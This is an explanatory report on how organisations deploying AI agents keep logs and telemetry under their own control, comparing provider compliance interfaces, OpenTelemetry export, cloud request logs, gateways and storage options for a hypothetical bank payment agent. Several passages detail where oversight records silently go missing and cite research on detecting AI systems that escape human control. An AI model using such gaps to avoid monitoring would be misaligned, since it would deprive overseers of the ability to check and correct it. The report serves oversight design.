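# Repatriated observability: keeping the logs and telemetry of AI agents under the deploying organisation's control

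## Who holds the records of an agent's work, and what it means to bring them back

Repatriated observability means that an organisation deploying AI agents keeps the records of what they did on infrastructure it controls, and also controls the encryption keys and access rules for those records. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can open files, query databases, message other agents and send instructions to outside services, often through many steps without a person approving each one. Several companies are usually involved in running such a system, and each holds its own partial record.

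Searches turn up no settled technical definition of "repatriated observability". The closest term is "cloud repatriation", the practice of moving computing workloads from a rented public cloud back to a company's own machines. Broadcom's *Infrastructure Observability Can Help Navigate Cloud Repatriation*, a vendor's blog post, uses both words, but there "observability" means monitoring workloads that have already moved. The trade magazine Intelligent CIO Middle East suggests that the harder part of cloud repatriation may come after the move, when a company needs the tools and people to run what it has taken back. The same applies to logs. But unlike a workload, which stops running in the cloud once it has moved, a log can remain in its old location after the company has brought back a copy.

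### One payment, six records

In a hypothetical case, a business customer asks its bank to pay an overdue invoice, and the bank gives the job to an agent. The agent reads the customer's file, then calls a language model that an outside company hosts to work out what to do next. It asks another agent, run by a supplier that checks payee details, whether the account on the invoice is genuine. Finally, it sends a payment instruction to a payment service. The bank is the *deploying organisation*, the company or public body that puts an agent to work and answers for its use. The *model provider* is the company that develops the model and serves it, directly or through a cloud partner.

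Systems like this emit *telemetry*, data about their own behaviour. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides tools for making software produce this data, and its *Observability primer* defines the basic types. A *log* is a timestamped message, such as "10:04:07, payment accepted". A *metric* is a number aggregated over a period, such as payments per hour. A *span* records one unit of work, such as a model call, with its timing and some descriptive fields. A *trace* links the spans of one request to show its path from start to finish. Observability is the ability to use this data to answer questions about a system without knowing its inner workings.

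OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still under development, also defines a vocabulary for agents. The bank's task would become a trace with an "invoke_agent" span at the top. The spans below it would be a "chat" span for each model call, "execute_tool" spans for the file lookup and the payment, and another "invoke_agent" span for the question to the supplier. The spans can carry the model's name, the number of tokens (word fragments) that went in and came out, and any error. The conventions class message text as "opt-in", so a bank that accepts the defaults can hold an unbroken trace of the payment without any record of what the model read or wrote.

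The model provider receives that text. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, assume that the provider logs the input, output, time, session and customer account for each call. The provider receives nothing else, so it cannot see the agent's tools, its actions in the world, or what the customer's software did to the text beforehand. In the bank's case, the provider would hold the parts of the customer file that the agent put into its prompt and the model's proposal to pay, but no evidence that money moved.

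The agent platform, which runs the cycle of model calls and tool calls, is closer to the agent's actions, but its records can be poor. *Soei* (2026), a paper on the observability of coding agents, describes the session logs of vendor tools as incomplete and vendor-specific, with formats that change without notice. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes an even thinner record on Agentverse, a hosted platform where customers have to poll a log that covers only a rolling window of recent activity, with no searchable history and no standard tracing. If the bank's customer disputes the payment a month later, a bank on such a platform may find that the relevant log entries are gone. These findings concern particular products, and other platforms may do better.

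Many firms also send telemetry to a monitoring vendor such as LangSmith, Langfuse or Datadog. According to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), these services capture the tree of steps in a run, with tool calls, model inputs and outputs, token counts and latency. *AI Trust OS* (2026) adds the retrieval steps that came before a model call, and whether software removed personal data from the logged text. The monitoring vendor may well have the fullest record of the payment of any outside party, but it has only what the bank's software sent. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), traces are often just a sample, instrumentation has gaps, and the context linking one span to the next can be lost between services. The agent's reasons are harder to recover than its actions. Customers can attach them as custom fields, but *Reasoning Provenance*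 notes that each implementation does this differently, which makes runs hard to compare.

The payment service, which owns the tool that the agent used last, logs the instruction, the account behind it, the time and the result, but it does not see the invoice or the prompt. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a tool provider knows only the outputs that concern its own service, though its logs may reveal more about the tool's effects than the logs of whoever runs the agent. The supplier has records of the bank's question, its own answer and the steps in between, which may include calls to a different model provider, but it does not know what the bank did with the answer.

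The bank's own systems record that the agent opened the customer file, which credentials it used, and what left the account. Unless the bank arranged otherwise beforehand, it does not have the model's text, the platform's log of steps, or the supplier's working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how planning and deliberation in these systems are spread over many agents and handoffs, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning.

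The bank's payment is an example of a *federated setting*, in which separate bodies each run part of a system and keep their own records. The bodies may be different organisations working on one task, as they are here, or separately governed sites of one organisation, such as a bank's subsidiaries in two countries, each with its own regulator and log store. Records can be divided in the same way even within a single team. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an IT-operations system in which five agents each write their own log, so following a request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached.

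A 2026 incident shows how dividing the records can hinder an investigation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, contained it and began to reconstruct what the attacker had done. OpenAI had meanwhile noticed anomalous activity inside one of its own evaluations. Each company had good evidence about its own half of the incident. But according to Chocron and colleagues, nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations connected, because the attack traffic contained no standard way for Hugging Face to identify OpenAI as the vendor responsible.

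### The five powers of custody

Custody of the bank's records consists of five powers that different parties can hold: storing the records, holding the keys that decrypt them, granting people and programs access to them, analysing their contents, and deleting them.

In practice, different parties can hold these powers. OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing would let OpenAI store a customer's data while the customer controls the encryption keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). An industry body quoted in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a similar breakdown from the banks' side. Eight of its members worked with Anthropic on who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. That list covers four of the five powers but omits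 deletion, which matters a lot when a regulator or court wants the records preserved.

Access can also be partial. Chan and colleagues distinguish the granularity of what a party may see (summary statistics, records without names, or fully identifiable records) from the quantity (everything, the results of approved searches, or single records on request). A bank could let an outside investigator see every record of one disputed payment and nothing else.

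Legal ownership of logs does not guarantee control over them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), which discusses data centres and national power grids, distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal title, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system and act on what one sees. The distinction also applies to logs, since a contract can name the bank as their owner and still leave all five powers with somebody else.

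### Four arrangements

The table shows four ways the bank and its model provider might divide the five powers. Agent platforms and monitoring vendors allow similar divisions.

| Power | Provider-held | Provider-held, with an exported copy | Customer-held, with the provider's automated analysis | Wholly self-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Provider | Provider; the bank stores a second copy | Bank | Bank |
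| Holding keys | Provider, or the bank if the contract allows | Each for its own copy | Bank | Bank |
| Granting access | Provider | Each for its own copy | Bank, which admits the provider's software | Bank |
| Running analysis | Provider | Both, separately | Provider's software; the bank can add its own | Bank |
| Deleting | Provider, on its own schedule | Each for its own copy | Bank, subject to the contract | Bank |

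A provider can hold records under strict controls. In mid-2026 Anthropic did this for organisations that had set up workspaces without data retention. It deleted the data after 30 days, except where its automated systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it, and eligible customers could add their own encryption keys. Anthropic also recorded every access in a tamper-proof log that reviewers could not suppress. A bank under these terms has real protection, but it still depends on the provider to store the data, decide who sees it, and delete it on time.

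Exporting a copy lets the bank search the records, keep them for as long as it likes and join them to its payment ledger, provided that the provider's export interface supplies what it needs. But the provider remains a custodian too, because it still holds its own copy under the same keys and deletion schedule. An intruder at the provider can still reach that copy, and a court can still order the provider to produce it. From here on, "repatriation" means a transfer of custody in which the deploying organisation gains the five powers and the outside party gives them up, apart from any it keeps by explicit agreement.

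OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines *zero data retention* (ZDR) as a promise that the company does not retain prompts or model responses after it has processed a request. ZDR removes the provider's copy but does not create one at the bank, so if the bank has not logged the exchange itself, no one has. The provider can still check text for misuse as it passes through, without storing it. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some cloud providers already offered no-logging terms on the condition that they could run such checks, but that Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

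In a newer compromise, the customer holds the records and the provider analyses them automatically. The leading example is Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the activity data can sit in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's keys and access policies, and alerts go to the customer. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a phased rollout, so few organisations can have much experience with it yet. The arrangement counts as repatriation under the definition above, although the customer agrees to share one power, analysis, with the provider.

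In the wholly self-run arrangement, the bank operates the platform, the log store and the analysis, and perhaps a downloadable model as well. If it still calls a hosted model, the text must pass through the provider's machines during each call, whatever happens to the logs afterwards. DataRobot, which sells an AI platform and so has an interest in the matter, points out a drawback of self-managed systems, which is that when one fails, no external operator can diagnose the fault or close gaps in the telemetry. With vendor-run software, the company that operates the system also holds the signals it needs to repair it.

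None of the four arrangements gives the bank every record. It can bring back the records that the model provider, the agent platform and the monitoring vendor keep about work done on its behalf. But the supplier's log of its own agent and the payment service's log of its own transactions are those companies' business records. The bank has no obvious claim to take them, so it has to rely on the companies to cooperate.

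### Motives, and the outsiders with a claim to look

Organisations want custody for four main reasons. The first is confidentiality, because prompts can contain customer files and trade secrets, and each additional holder is another place they can leak from. Breaches and court orders have increased this worry. The second is legal duty. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms felt unable to adopt models whose provider stored their data, and cited privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Third, some organisations want independence from vendors, which standard formats make easier because OpenTelemetry deliberately leaves the storage and display of telemetry to other tools. The fourth is cost, because monitoring vendors often charge by the volume of data they receive, which gives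 customers a reason to record less than they should.

Bringing records in-house also makes them harder for outsiders to see. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used a literature review and 14 expert interviews to study how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped from human control. They found that agents leave fewer externally visible traces as they move from cloud hosting to hybrid and then fully local operation, and that many of the most diagnostic records, such as model telemetry and internal API logs, are proprietary anyway. Their framework is exploratory and not based on a confirmed incident, but their point about visibility hardly depends on one.

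Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they asked early on who could supply it when deployment is decentralised. Most of their paper assumes a "deployer", a company that operates an AI system, serves it to users and sees inputs and outputs by default. (In the bank's case, the deployer would be the model provider or the agent platform rather than the bank.) But users can run downloadable models themselves, or combine systems from several deployers so that none of them sees the whole. For those cases, Chan and colleagues turn to two other groups. Compute providers, who rent out the hardware, can detect very large deployments by their resource use and ask for proof that the user keeps proper records. Tool and service providers can refuse agents that carry no identifier.

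Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in relying on either tool providers or compute providers to monitor agents. An agent can avoid a tool's programming interface by imitating a human user. A few compute providers serve most of the market, so having them monitor their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. As one possible mitigation, Chan and colleagues mention, but do not develop, decentralised custody schemes in which users or their accountable representatives decide how the data is used. Repatriation is a version of this idea for organisations, but it does not settle what the custodian owes to everyone else.

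At least three outside parties have a serious claim to see some of the bank's records. The model provider wants to know whether anyone is misusing its model, and OpenAI argues that some serious risks become visible only across multiple interactions, which a provider cannot examine together if it doesn't retain them. Incident responders, whether they work for the bank, the supplier or a victim elsewhere, need to reconstruct events quickly from logs held by several organisations. Auditors need evidence of how the agent behaved over months, and after repatriation they have to get much of it from the bank, which is the organisation they are auditing and is able to delete that evidence.

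## Getting the records out of provider and platform systems

The bank has to collect its records before it can show them to anyone, and it has four common ways to do so. It can download them from the model provider through a compliance interface. It can have the agent software send telemetry to a server that the bank runs. If it reaches the model through a cloud company, it can switch on that company's log of model requests. Or it can send all agent traffic through a *gateway*, a server of its own that records each call. Each method records the agent's work at a different point, so each misses different things.

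Providers' compliance interfaces cover ready-made agents much better than custom ones. The bank's payment agent is custom software that calls a model with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's program. The bank's employees may also use ready-made agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and Cowork, which does office tasks.

### The provider's compliance interface

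Anthropic's Compliance API gives customers two different kinds of record. One is the Activity Feed, a list of events. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, each entry gives the time, the organisation, the type of event and the actor, who may be a signed-in user, a program with an API key, or Anthropic itself. Events become searchable within about a minute and stay available for six years. An entry can show that an employee uploaded a file at 10:04 from a particular network address, but the feed contains no prompts or model responses.

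The entries are easy to misread. A "viewed" event means an app loaded some content, possibly in the background, so it doesn't prove that anyone looked at it. Processes that Anthropic runs on a user's behalf can appear under that user's name. When a retention policy deletes a chat, the feed records no deletion. Since 24 September 2026 the feed has also omitted the names of files and documents, even from events that predate the change. The bank can usually look up a name from the file's identifier, but not after someone has deleted the file. If the bank had already downloaded the older events, it would still have the names, which is a fairly good reason to keep a copy.

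Session transcripts, the other record, do contain the text. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced them as a beta for customers on the Claude Enterprise plan. A blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions*, dates the launch to 11 August 2026. The beta covered Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, and Claude Code in the command line and the desktop app. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* also listed the Claude Science desktop app, add-ins for Microsoft 365 and Google's office programs, the Chrome extension's built-in chat, and Claude Tag, which works inside Slack.

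The exclusions changed much less. Anthropic still provides no transcripts for Claude Code sessions that use an API key or run on cloud infrastructure instead of the user's machine. It also provides none for sessions that go through the model services of Amazon (Bedrock), Google Cloud (called Vertex AI in Anthropic's August announcement) or Microsoft (Foundry). Anthropic assembles local transcripts from requests as they reach its own API, which at least explains the gap for sessions on other companies' clouds. Transcripts of local sessions under zero data retention are also missing.

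According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, workloads that use an API key produce administrative events in the Activity Feed but expose no prompts or responses. Even with every compliance feature switched on, the bank could not download what its payment agent read or wrote through this interface.

Even transcripts of covered sessions leave out tool definitions, images and the model's thinking. Transcripts of local sessions also replace the system prompt (the standing instructions that the software gives the model) with a marker. Anthropic cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a tool result at 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more, up to about one megabyte. Because Anthropic records local sessions at its own servers, their transcripts show what Claude was asked and what it returned, but not anything that happened on the employee's computer and never reached the API.

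Investigators also need to know what the labels mean. Agent software normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new request. If Anthropic cannot match an assistant message in that history to a response it captured, the transcript marks the message "client_asserted", meaning that nobody has verified who wrote it. The label "not_captured" doesn't prove that no record exists, because Anthropic also uses it for content that its data-handling policies withhold. A "404 Not Found" reply to a request for a local session doesn't show whether the session never existed, belongs to an organisation outside the customer's access, falls under zero data retention, or has passed its retention date.

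This route exports records rather than repatriating them, because Anthropic keeps its own copy of local session transcripts for six years by default, or for a finite period the customer sets. Cloud sessions have no default retention period, and the customer cannot retrieve a session after a user deletes it. Claude Tag transcripts disappear when someone deletes the Slack channel. A bank that may need these records has to download them before they expire or are deleted.

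It also has to allow for the time that a large download takes. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API*, all the endpoints (the addresses from which a program requests data) share a limit of 600 requests a minute across the customer's parent organisation. Suppose investigators at the bank want 50,000 local transcripts, and each takes one request:

50,000 requests ÷ 600 requests per minute ≈ 83 minutes

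That time is a minimum. Listing the sessions adds only about ten seconds, because one request can list 500 of them. Long sessions add more, because each response holds 100 messages by default and 1,000 at most. If the average transcript takes three requests, the download takes 250 minutes. The bank's routine monitoring uses the same allowance, so if it makes 100 requests a minute, even a download with one request per transcript takes 100 minutes instead of 83. Cloud sessions have a second limit besides the shared one.

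Downloading a little at a time avoids the rush but can leave permanent gaps. New activity takes a few minutes to become searchable, so if each run requests only sessions updated since the exact time of the previous run, it can miss a session whose last message was not yet searchable then. Anthropic recommends that customers overlap the time windows and discard duplicates. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* adds that each query to the Compliance API creates its own event, so the bank can see which of its keys someone used to read compliance data.

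In December 2025 OpenAI launched its Compliance Logs Platform, which supplies records in files that OpenAI describes as immutable, each covering a window of time. In OpenAI's quickstart guide (2025), a program requests files of one event type after a given time, downloads each file, and repeats from the point where the last batch ended. The number of requests therefore depends on the number of files, whereas Anthropic's interface needs at least one request for every transcript.

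The available history may be much shorter, though. *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, from the data-connector company Fivetran's documentation, says that a limit at the source lets it fetch only the last 30 days of several log types, including conversation messages. If so, a customer who waits two months to investigate can no longer fetch the first month's records. OpenAI offers the platform only to Enterprise and Edu customers, so smaller organisations on cheaper plans need another way to get their records.

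When the provider runs the agent as well as the model, it can offer a fuller trace. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes how OpenAI records traces by default for the agents it hosts. In its example, a 97-second turn produces three spans for agents, eleven for model responses and ten for tool calls. Customers can download these traces in OpenTelemetry's format, but only if OpenAI has enabled export for their organisation. Delivery is not automatic, so customers fetch the traces one session at a time, after each turn has ended. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar interface, which returns one session's trace at a time from Salesforce's agent platform. For its own hosted agents, Anthropic provides a timeline in its console and the raw events through an API.

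### Telemetry from the agent's own software

In the second route, the agent software sends out records as it works, so the organisation doesn't depend on the provider's archive. An administrator gives the software the address of a *collector*, a server that receives telemetry and passes it on to storage. Claude Code and Cowork can both send records this way, as can programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for making custom agents. The SDK can send data to any system that accepts the OpenTelemetry Protocol, including one the customer hosts. If the bank had built its payment agent with the SDK, it could get a trace this way even though the Compliance API has no transcript.

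A common protocol delivers the data but doesn't make every agent use the same names for things. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardise those names. Besides the agent, model-call and tool-call spans, they define the names of attributes, the labelled values that a span carries. The model requested and the model that answered have separate attributes. In an example from henrikrexed's *Traces Reference*, the documentation of a plugin for the agent OpenClaw, the span for one agent turn records "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens" as 4,521, "gen_ai.usage.output_tokens" as 892 and "gen_ai.response.model" as "claude-opus-4-5". Below it are spans for individual tools, including a web request that took 1.2 seconds.

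With shared attributes, the bank could search for every call to a particular model across agents from different suppliers. But the conventions still had development status in late 2026, so names can change between versions, and products follow them only in part. The OpenClaw plugin names its top span "openclaw.request". Claude Code uses "claude_code.interaction" for a user's prompt and everything that follows from it, and "claude_code.llm_request" for a model call. A bank that runs both has to translate between their naming schemes before it can count model calls in one query.

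Message text is opt-in under the conventions, and Anthropic's products take a similar approach. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, Claude Code can output metrics, events and traces. Traces are in beta and off by default. Even when an administrator turns them on, Claude Code redacts user prompts, the details of tool inputs and the content that tools return, unless the separate setting for each is enabled. By default, the bank's records therefore include the length of an employee's prompt but not its text.

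Current versions of Anthropic's Cowork desktop app likewise send only metadata by default. An organisation that wants the text has to deploy a setting to each employee's device. Some older versions send the text if nobody has configured the setting, so a bank with a mix of versions may receive more than it planned for. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app send only metadata, whatever the administrator chooses. The metadata includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, which affects how the bank should store it.

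Telemetry has some information that transcripts lack. A Claude Code event records whether a tool call was accepted or rejected, and whether that decision came from a person, a saved rule or an automatic check. This makes telemetry the better place for the bank to check whether an employee approved a dangerous command. Other fields cover cost and the machine's environment. An optional setting logs entire requests to the model, including the system prompt, which Anthropic withholds from local transcripts.

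Anthropic nevertheless recommends the Compliance API for retrieving the content of Cowork and Claude Code sessions, and presents OpenTelemetry as a live stream for monitoring, alerts and cost analysis. That division makes sense because Anthropic captures transcripts at its servers and keeps them for later, while the Cowork exporter by default runs on the employee's device and depends on that device's settings and network connection. If the exporter fails, the events may never arrive. Telemetry also mostly records facts about tool results, such as their size and whether the call succeeded.

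The line between monitoring and audit is not always firm. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes the telemetry from its Microsoft 365 add-ins as a full audit trail that includes prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents. Customers can receive it even if they reach Claude through Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* specifies a tree of spans for every turn. Whether a record is usable as audit evidence depends on its content and how reliably it arrives, neither of which the OpenTelemetry format determines.

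The weak point of this route is that exports can fail unnoticed. Cowork can send telemetry as HTTP/JSON or HTTP/protobuf, two ways of encoding the same data, and the administrator has to choose the one the collector accepts. A collector that accepts only gRPC, another common protocol, can read neither. The agent keeps working when an export fails, so employees have no reason to suspect a problem.

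Credentials can cause the same kind of gap. Some organisations use a script to generate the credentials that Claude Code presents to the collector. If the script fails, the collector receives nothing from that session until the script works again. Under gRPC, Claude Code doesn't use the script's output. Claude Code can write export errors to a debug log, but that log is on the machine running the agent, where the security team may never see it. Anthropic suggests starting a session and checking that a metric called "claude_code.session.count" reaches the storage system. A bank that collects both telemetry and Compliance API records can also compare them, because they share user and organisation identifiers. An employee with many transcripts and no telemetry probably has a broken exporter.

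An organisation that owns its collector can still miss records, either because of local choices or because the vendor decides what its software can emit. An administrator can lock the address that telemetry goes to, but a developer can still turn off metrics or events unless the administrator locks those settings too. Claude Code's optional record of what a tool returned covers only calls that succeed. From version 2.1.312, Claude Code no longer sends a separate event for safety checks, and no setting restores it. Refused tool calls still appear in another event, but that event doesn't always show which check refused them.

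The bank's own telemetry doesn't change what the model provider keeps under its contract.

### The cloud platform's request log

Many organisations call models through a cloud company they already use. The cloud company, rather than the model developer, then normally provides the log of model requests. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers model invocation logging, which is off by default. Once an administrator enables it in a region, Bedrock writes the input, output and some metadata of model calls in that region to storage in the customer's own Amazon account. A separate Amazon service, CloudTrail, records which account made a call and when, but not the prompt text.

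This suits the bank's payment agent well. The log works at the level of model calls, so it covers custom software like this agent. The bank also controls the storage from the start. The log fills the gap in Anthropic's transcripts for Claude Code on Bedrock too. The bank has to turn it on in every region where its agents call a model, or the text of some calls won't be logged.

Like the model provider's own records, this log shows what the model proposed, such as a payment of £8,000, but not whether the agent's software sent that instruction unchanged, changed the amount first or discarded it. If the software feeds the payment service's reply back to the model, the log will include that reply as input to the next call, but only in the form the software passed it on. The bank also needs its tool logs for direct evidence of what happened.

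The terms for each model determine whether the cloud company or the model developer also keeps a copy. The bank may also have less insight into access to that copy. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service for eligible customers that adds an event to the Activity Feed when Anthropic accesses their data. The service does not cover Claude models on Bedrock or Google's managed service, and the document refers customers to those platforms' controls.

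### The gateway

A gateway gives the bank control of the recording. The bank configures each agent to send its model requests to the gateway. The gateway checks who is calling, logs the request, forwards it to the provider, records the response and returns it to the agent. codenote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan Without Upgrading*, a personal blog post, lists what this captures, including the complete prompt and response, token counts, cost, time and user details. Because the gateway sits between the agent and the provider, one log can cover models from several companies. Unlike a compliance download, a gateway can also block a request before the provider receives it.

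A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. An employee who opens a chatbot in a web browser bypasses it, so codenote's design adds browser monitoring and network controls. Agents that run in a provider's cloud are even harder to record, because their model calls don't need to cross the customer's network. OpenAI's programming agent Codex is one example. According to *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, documentation from the vendor Speakeasy, Codex tasks that run in OpenAI's cloud emit no telemetry from the user's device, so OpenAI's own feed is the only source for their token counts.

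Like the cloud log, a gateway for model traffic records the proposal to pay the invoice but not the payment. To see the instruction that reaches the payment service, the bank has to route tool calls through a gateway as well. This takes more work, because each tool may have its own protocol and credentials. But the bank then has a record of what left its systems, and that record doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

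Adding a gateway can also make records harder to match. When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic with tracing on, it sends a trace identifier with each request. When it connects through a custom address, it omits the identifier by default, because some intermediate servers reject headers they don't recognise. Unless the bank turns the identifier back on, its gateway log and agent traces will lack the most convenient field for matching them.

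Anthropic's inference hooks do something similar for traffic that the customer cannot easily reroute. Before the model processes a prompt covered by the customer's policy, Anthropic sends the prompt to a security server run by the customer, which can refuse it. The hook runs before the model answers, so the bank needs another way to record the response. With a hook or a gateway, the provider still receives every prompt that the bank allows through, and can keep it for as long as the contract permits.

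### Records that no route brings back

If the bank sets all this up only after a customer disputes a payment, it will find almost nothing about that payment. Anthropic's Activity Feed starts when an organisation first enables the Compliance API and omits earlier events. Sessions that ended before transcript capture began are also missing. If someone turns the Compliance API off for a week in a standalone Claude Console account, the kind developers use to manage API work, the feed records the change but will never contain most of that week's events. Collectors, cloud logs and gateways have the same limit, because they can store only what reaches them while they are running.

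Leaving records with the provider can help a customer who failed to prepare for an incident. OpenAI traces its hosted agents by default, so a customer may be able to get export enabled after an incident and still retrieve the earlier trace. A bank that takes over custody loses this advantage and has to do its own logging from the agent's first day.

Early preparation doesn't close the gap in records of the model's reasoning. Many current models generate intermediate text, often called thinking or reasoning, before they answer. Anthropic excludes this text from all session transcripts, and Claude Code redacts it even when an administrator turns on logging of complete requests and responses. A gateway or cloud log can record whatever reasoning the provider returns, but providers often return only a summary or nothing. If the payment agent chose the wrong account, the bank may have the invoice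 the agent read and the instruction it wrote, but no record of the reasoning between them.

Hyrax raises another question that activity logs leave open, which is whether anyone properly granted the agent its access. A transcript can show that the agent opened the customer file, but the evidence that it was authorised to do so is in other records. Linking the two requires an identifier that stays with the grant across systems.

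The table compares the routes on the questions an investigator is likely to ask. The first column of answers describes Anthropic's interface, and each of the others applies only if the bank has switched that route on.

| Question | Compliance interface | Telemetry from agent software | Cloud request log | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the task? | The signed-in user, where recorded; for custom agents, at most the API key | Usually the user, if the software attaches an identity | The cloud account or role that made the call | Whoever logged in to the gateway |
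| What did the model read and write? | Text from covered apps, with omissions; nothing from API-key workloads | Only if the bank enables content capture | Inputs and outputs of logged calls | Everything that passes through |
| Which tool did the agent call, and with what input? | Yes for covered apps, up to the size limits | The call by default; the input only if enabled | The call that the model proposed | The proposed call; the actual one if tool traffic also passes through |
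| Did a person approve the action? | No separate approval record | Yes, in Claude Code and Cowork | No | No, unless approvals also pass through |
| Did the payment go out? | Only the result that the tool reported | Whether the tool call succeeded | Only what the agent later told the model | The payment service's reply, if tool traffic passes through |
| Why did the model choose that account? | No thinking text | Claude Code redacts thinking | At most the reasoning that the provider returns | At most the reasoning that the provider returns |
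| Does it cover Claude Code on Bedrock? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the bank routes it that way |
| Does the provider keep a copy? | Yes, until deletion or expiry | Depends on the contract | Depends on the terms for the model | Depends on the contract |

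## Storing the records: infrastructure, keys, retention and cost

The bank can store its records in three ways. It can run the whole log store itself, run a monitoring vendor's software in its own cloud account (which vendors call "bring your own cloud", or BYOC), or leave the records on the vendor's machines, encrypted under a key that the bank manages. Each option gives the bank more control than an ordinary subscription, but only the first excludes the vendor entirely.

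| | Self-run store | Vendor's software in the bank's cloud account | Vendor's store under the bank's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | The bank's own or rented machines | The bank's cloud account | The vendor's cloud |
| Where searches go | They stay inside the bank | They run in the bank's account; in Datadog's version, the query and its results pass through Datadog | The vendor's machines |
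| Where the metadata goes | It stays inside the bank | The index stays with the bank; operating figures can go to the vendor | The vendor's machines |
| Who holds the keys | The bank | The bank | The bank holds the top key, and the vendor's service uses it to unlock the others |
| What the vendor can see | Nothing, unless the bank sends it something | Search results, and how busy the store is | Whatever its service decrypts while the key is active |

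### Three places to put the store

In a self-run store, the bank's collector writes to a database on machines that the bank controls, and staff search it through software that the bank also hosts. The bank is also responsible for protecting the data. According to *Encrypt your deployment data*, from the search and logging software company Elastic, clusters that customers manage themselves do not encrypt stored data by default, so the customer has to encrypt the disks. Elastic's hosted service does encrypt stored data by default, so a bank that moves from it to its own machines can lose that encryption unless it sets up its own.

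Datadog's version of BYOC dates from June 2026. TechTarget's *Datadog observability breaks away from SaaS with BYOC* reports that Datadog, which had previously sold only a hosted service, no longer requires customers to store their data in its cloud. The new product, BYOC Logs, grew out of Datadog's purchase of the startup Quickwit, according to LeMagIT's *Bring Your Own Cloud*.

According to Datadog's architecture documentation, a program in the customer's environment receives each log entry, applies any filtering or redaction rules, and passes it to an indexer. The indexer builds searchable files and writes them to the customer's object storage, a cloud service for holding files in bulk. A separate database, also the customer's, records where each file is. No log data leaves the customer's environment during these steps, although the customer sets the filtering rules through a website that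 Datadog hosts.

Searching, however, sends some records out of the bank's account. When an investigator at the bank looks up the disputed payment on Datadog's website, Datadog's backend forwards the query to search programs in the bank's account, which send the matching entries back to Datadog for display. If those entries include the invoice and the model's reply, Datadog's systems handle that text, while the rest of the archive stays where it is. Dashboards and automatic alerts query the store in the same way, so some results may leave the bank without anyone typing a search. The contract should therefore specify how long Datadog may keep these results.

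Datadog can also send commands over the link to create, update and delete indexes, the collections into which the store divides its logs, according to its documentation on the connection. Although the bank has the storage and the encryption keys, someone who took over its administrator account at Datadog might therefore be able to delete records in that storage. The bank can cut the connection by shutting down the search programs, which open it from the bank's side. Datadog warns that it then can't route queries or index commands to the store, so the bank's staff would also lose Datadog's search page.

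Datadog can also receive figures on how the store is running. Datadog's *Monitor BYOC Logs* lists the number of events indexed, their total size, the number of searches, and processor and disk use. These figures include no message text, but they would show that the bank's agents were busy one night or that somebody was searching the logs heavily.

Published accounts differ on which telemetry Datadog's customers can keep in their own infrastructure. TechTarget and LeMagIT report that Datadog now supports metrics, logs and traces there. Datadog's *Supported Features* covers only logs, and describes linking them to metrics and traces "sent to Datadog SaaS", its hosted service. *DASH 2026* (2026), Datadog's summary of its announcements, also mentions only logs. A bank that bought the product to keep its agents' traces in-house would therefore still be sending those traces to Datadog, along with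 any prompts in them, unless it recorded each step as a log entry instead. The product also lacks Datadog's security monitoring system, which checks logs for signs of attack.

Storing logs in a European data centre still leaves legal questions about processing data on a customer's behalf under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and about access by US providers, according to heise online's *Datadog expands observability platform to autonomous AI team colleague* (2026).

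Other vendors put the boundary in a different place. Braintrust's *Architecture* describes a logging service for AI applications in which records go straight to small programs in the customer's Amazon account and never pass through Braintrust's infrastructure. "Your data stays in your cloud" can describe either design, so a bank comparing BYOC products should ask what path a search result takes.

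### Staying tied to the vendor

Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that customers who take over storage of their data can still be locked in to a vendor. Many of Datadog's advanced features, including its database and cloud network monitoring, require Datadog's own collection program or its own version of the OpenTelemetry collector. Volk argues that proprietary collection makes it harder to get data out when changing vendors. He contrasts this with Elastic, which supports data from the standard open-source collector across all its monitoring services. He also says Datadog's customers get a polished, integrated platform in return.

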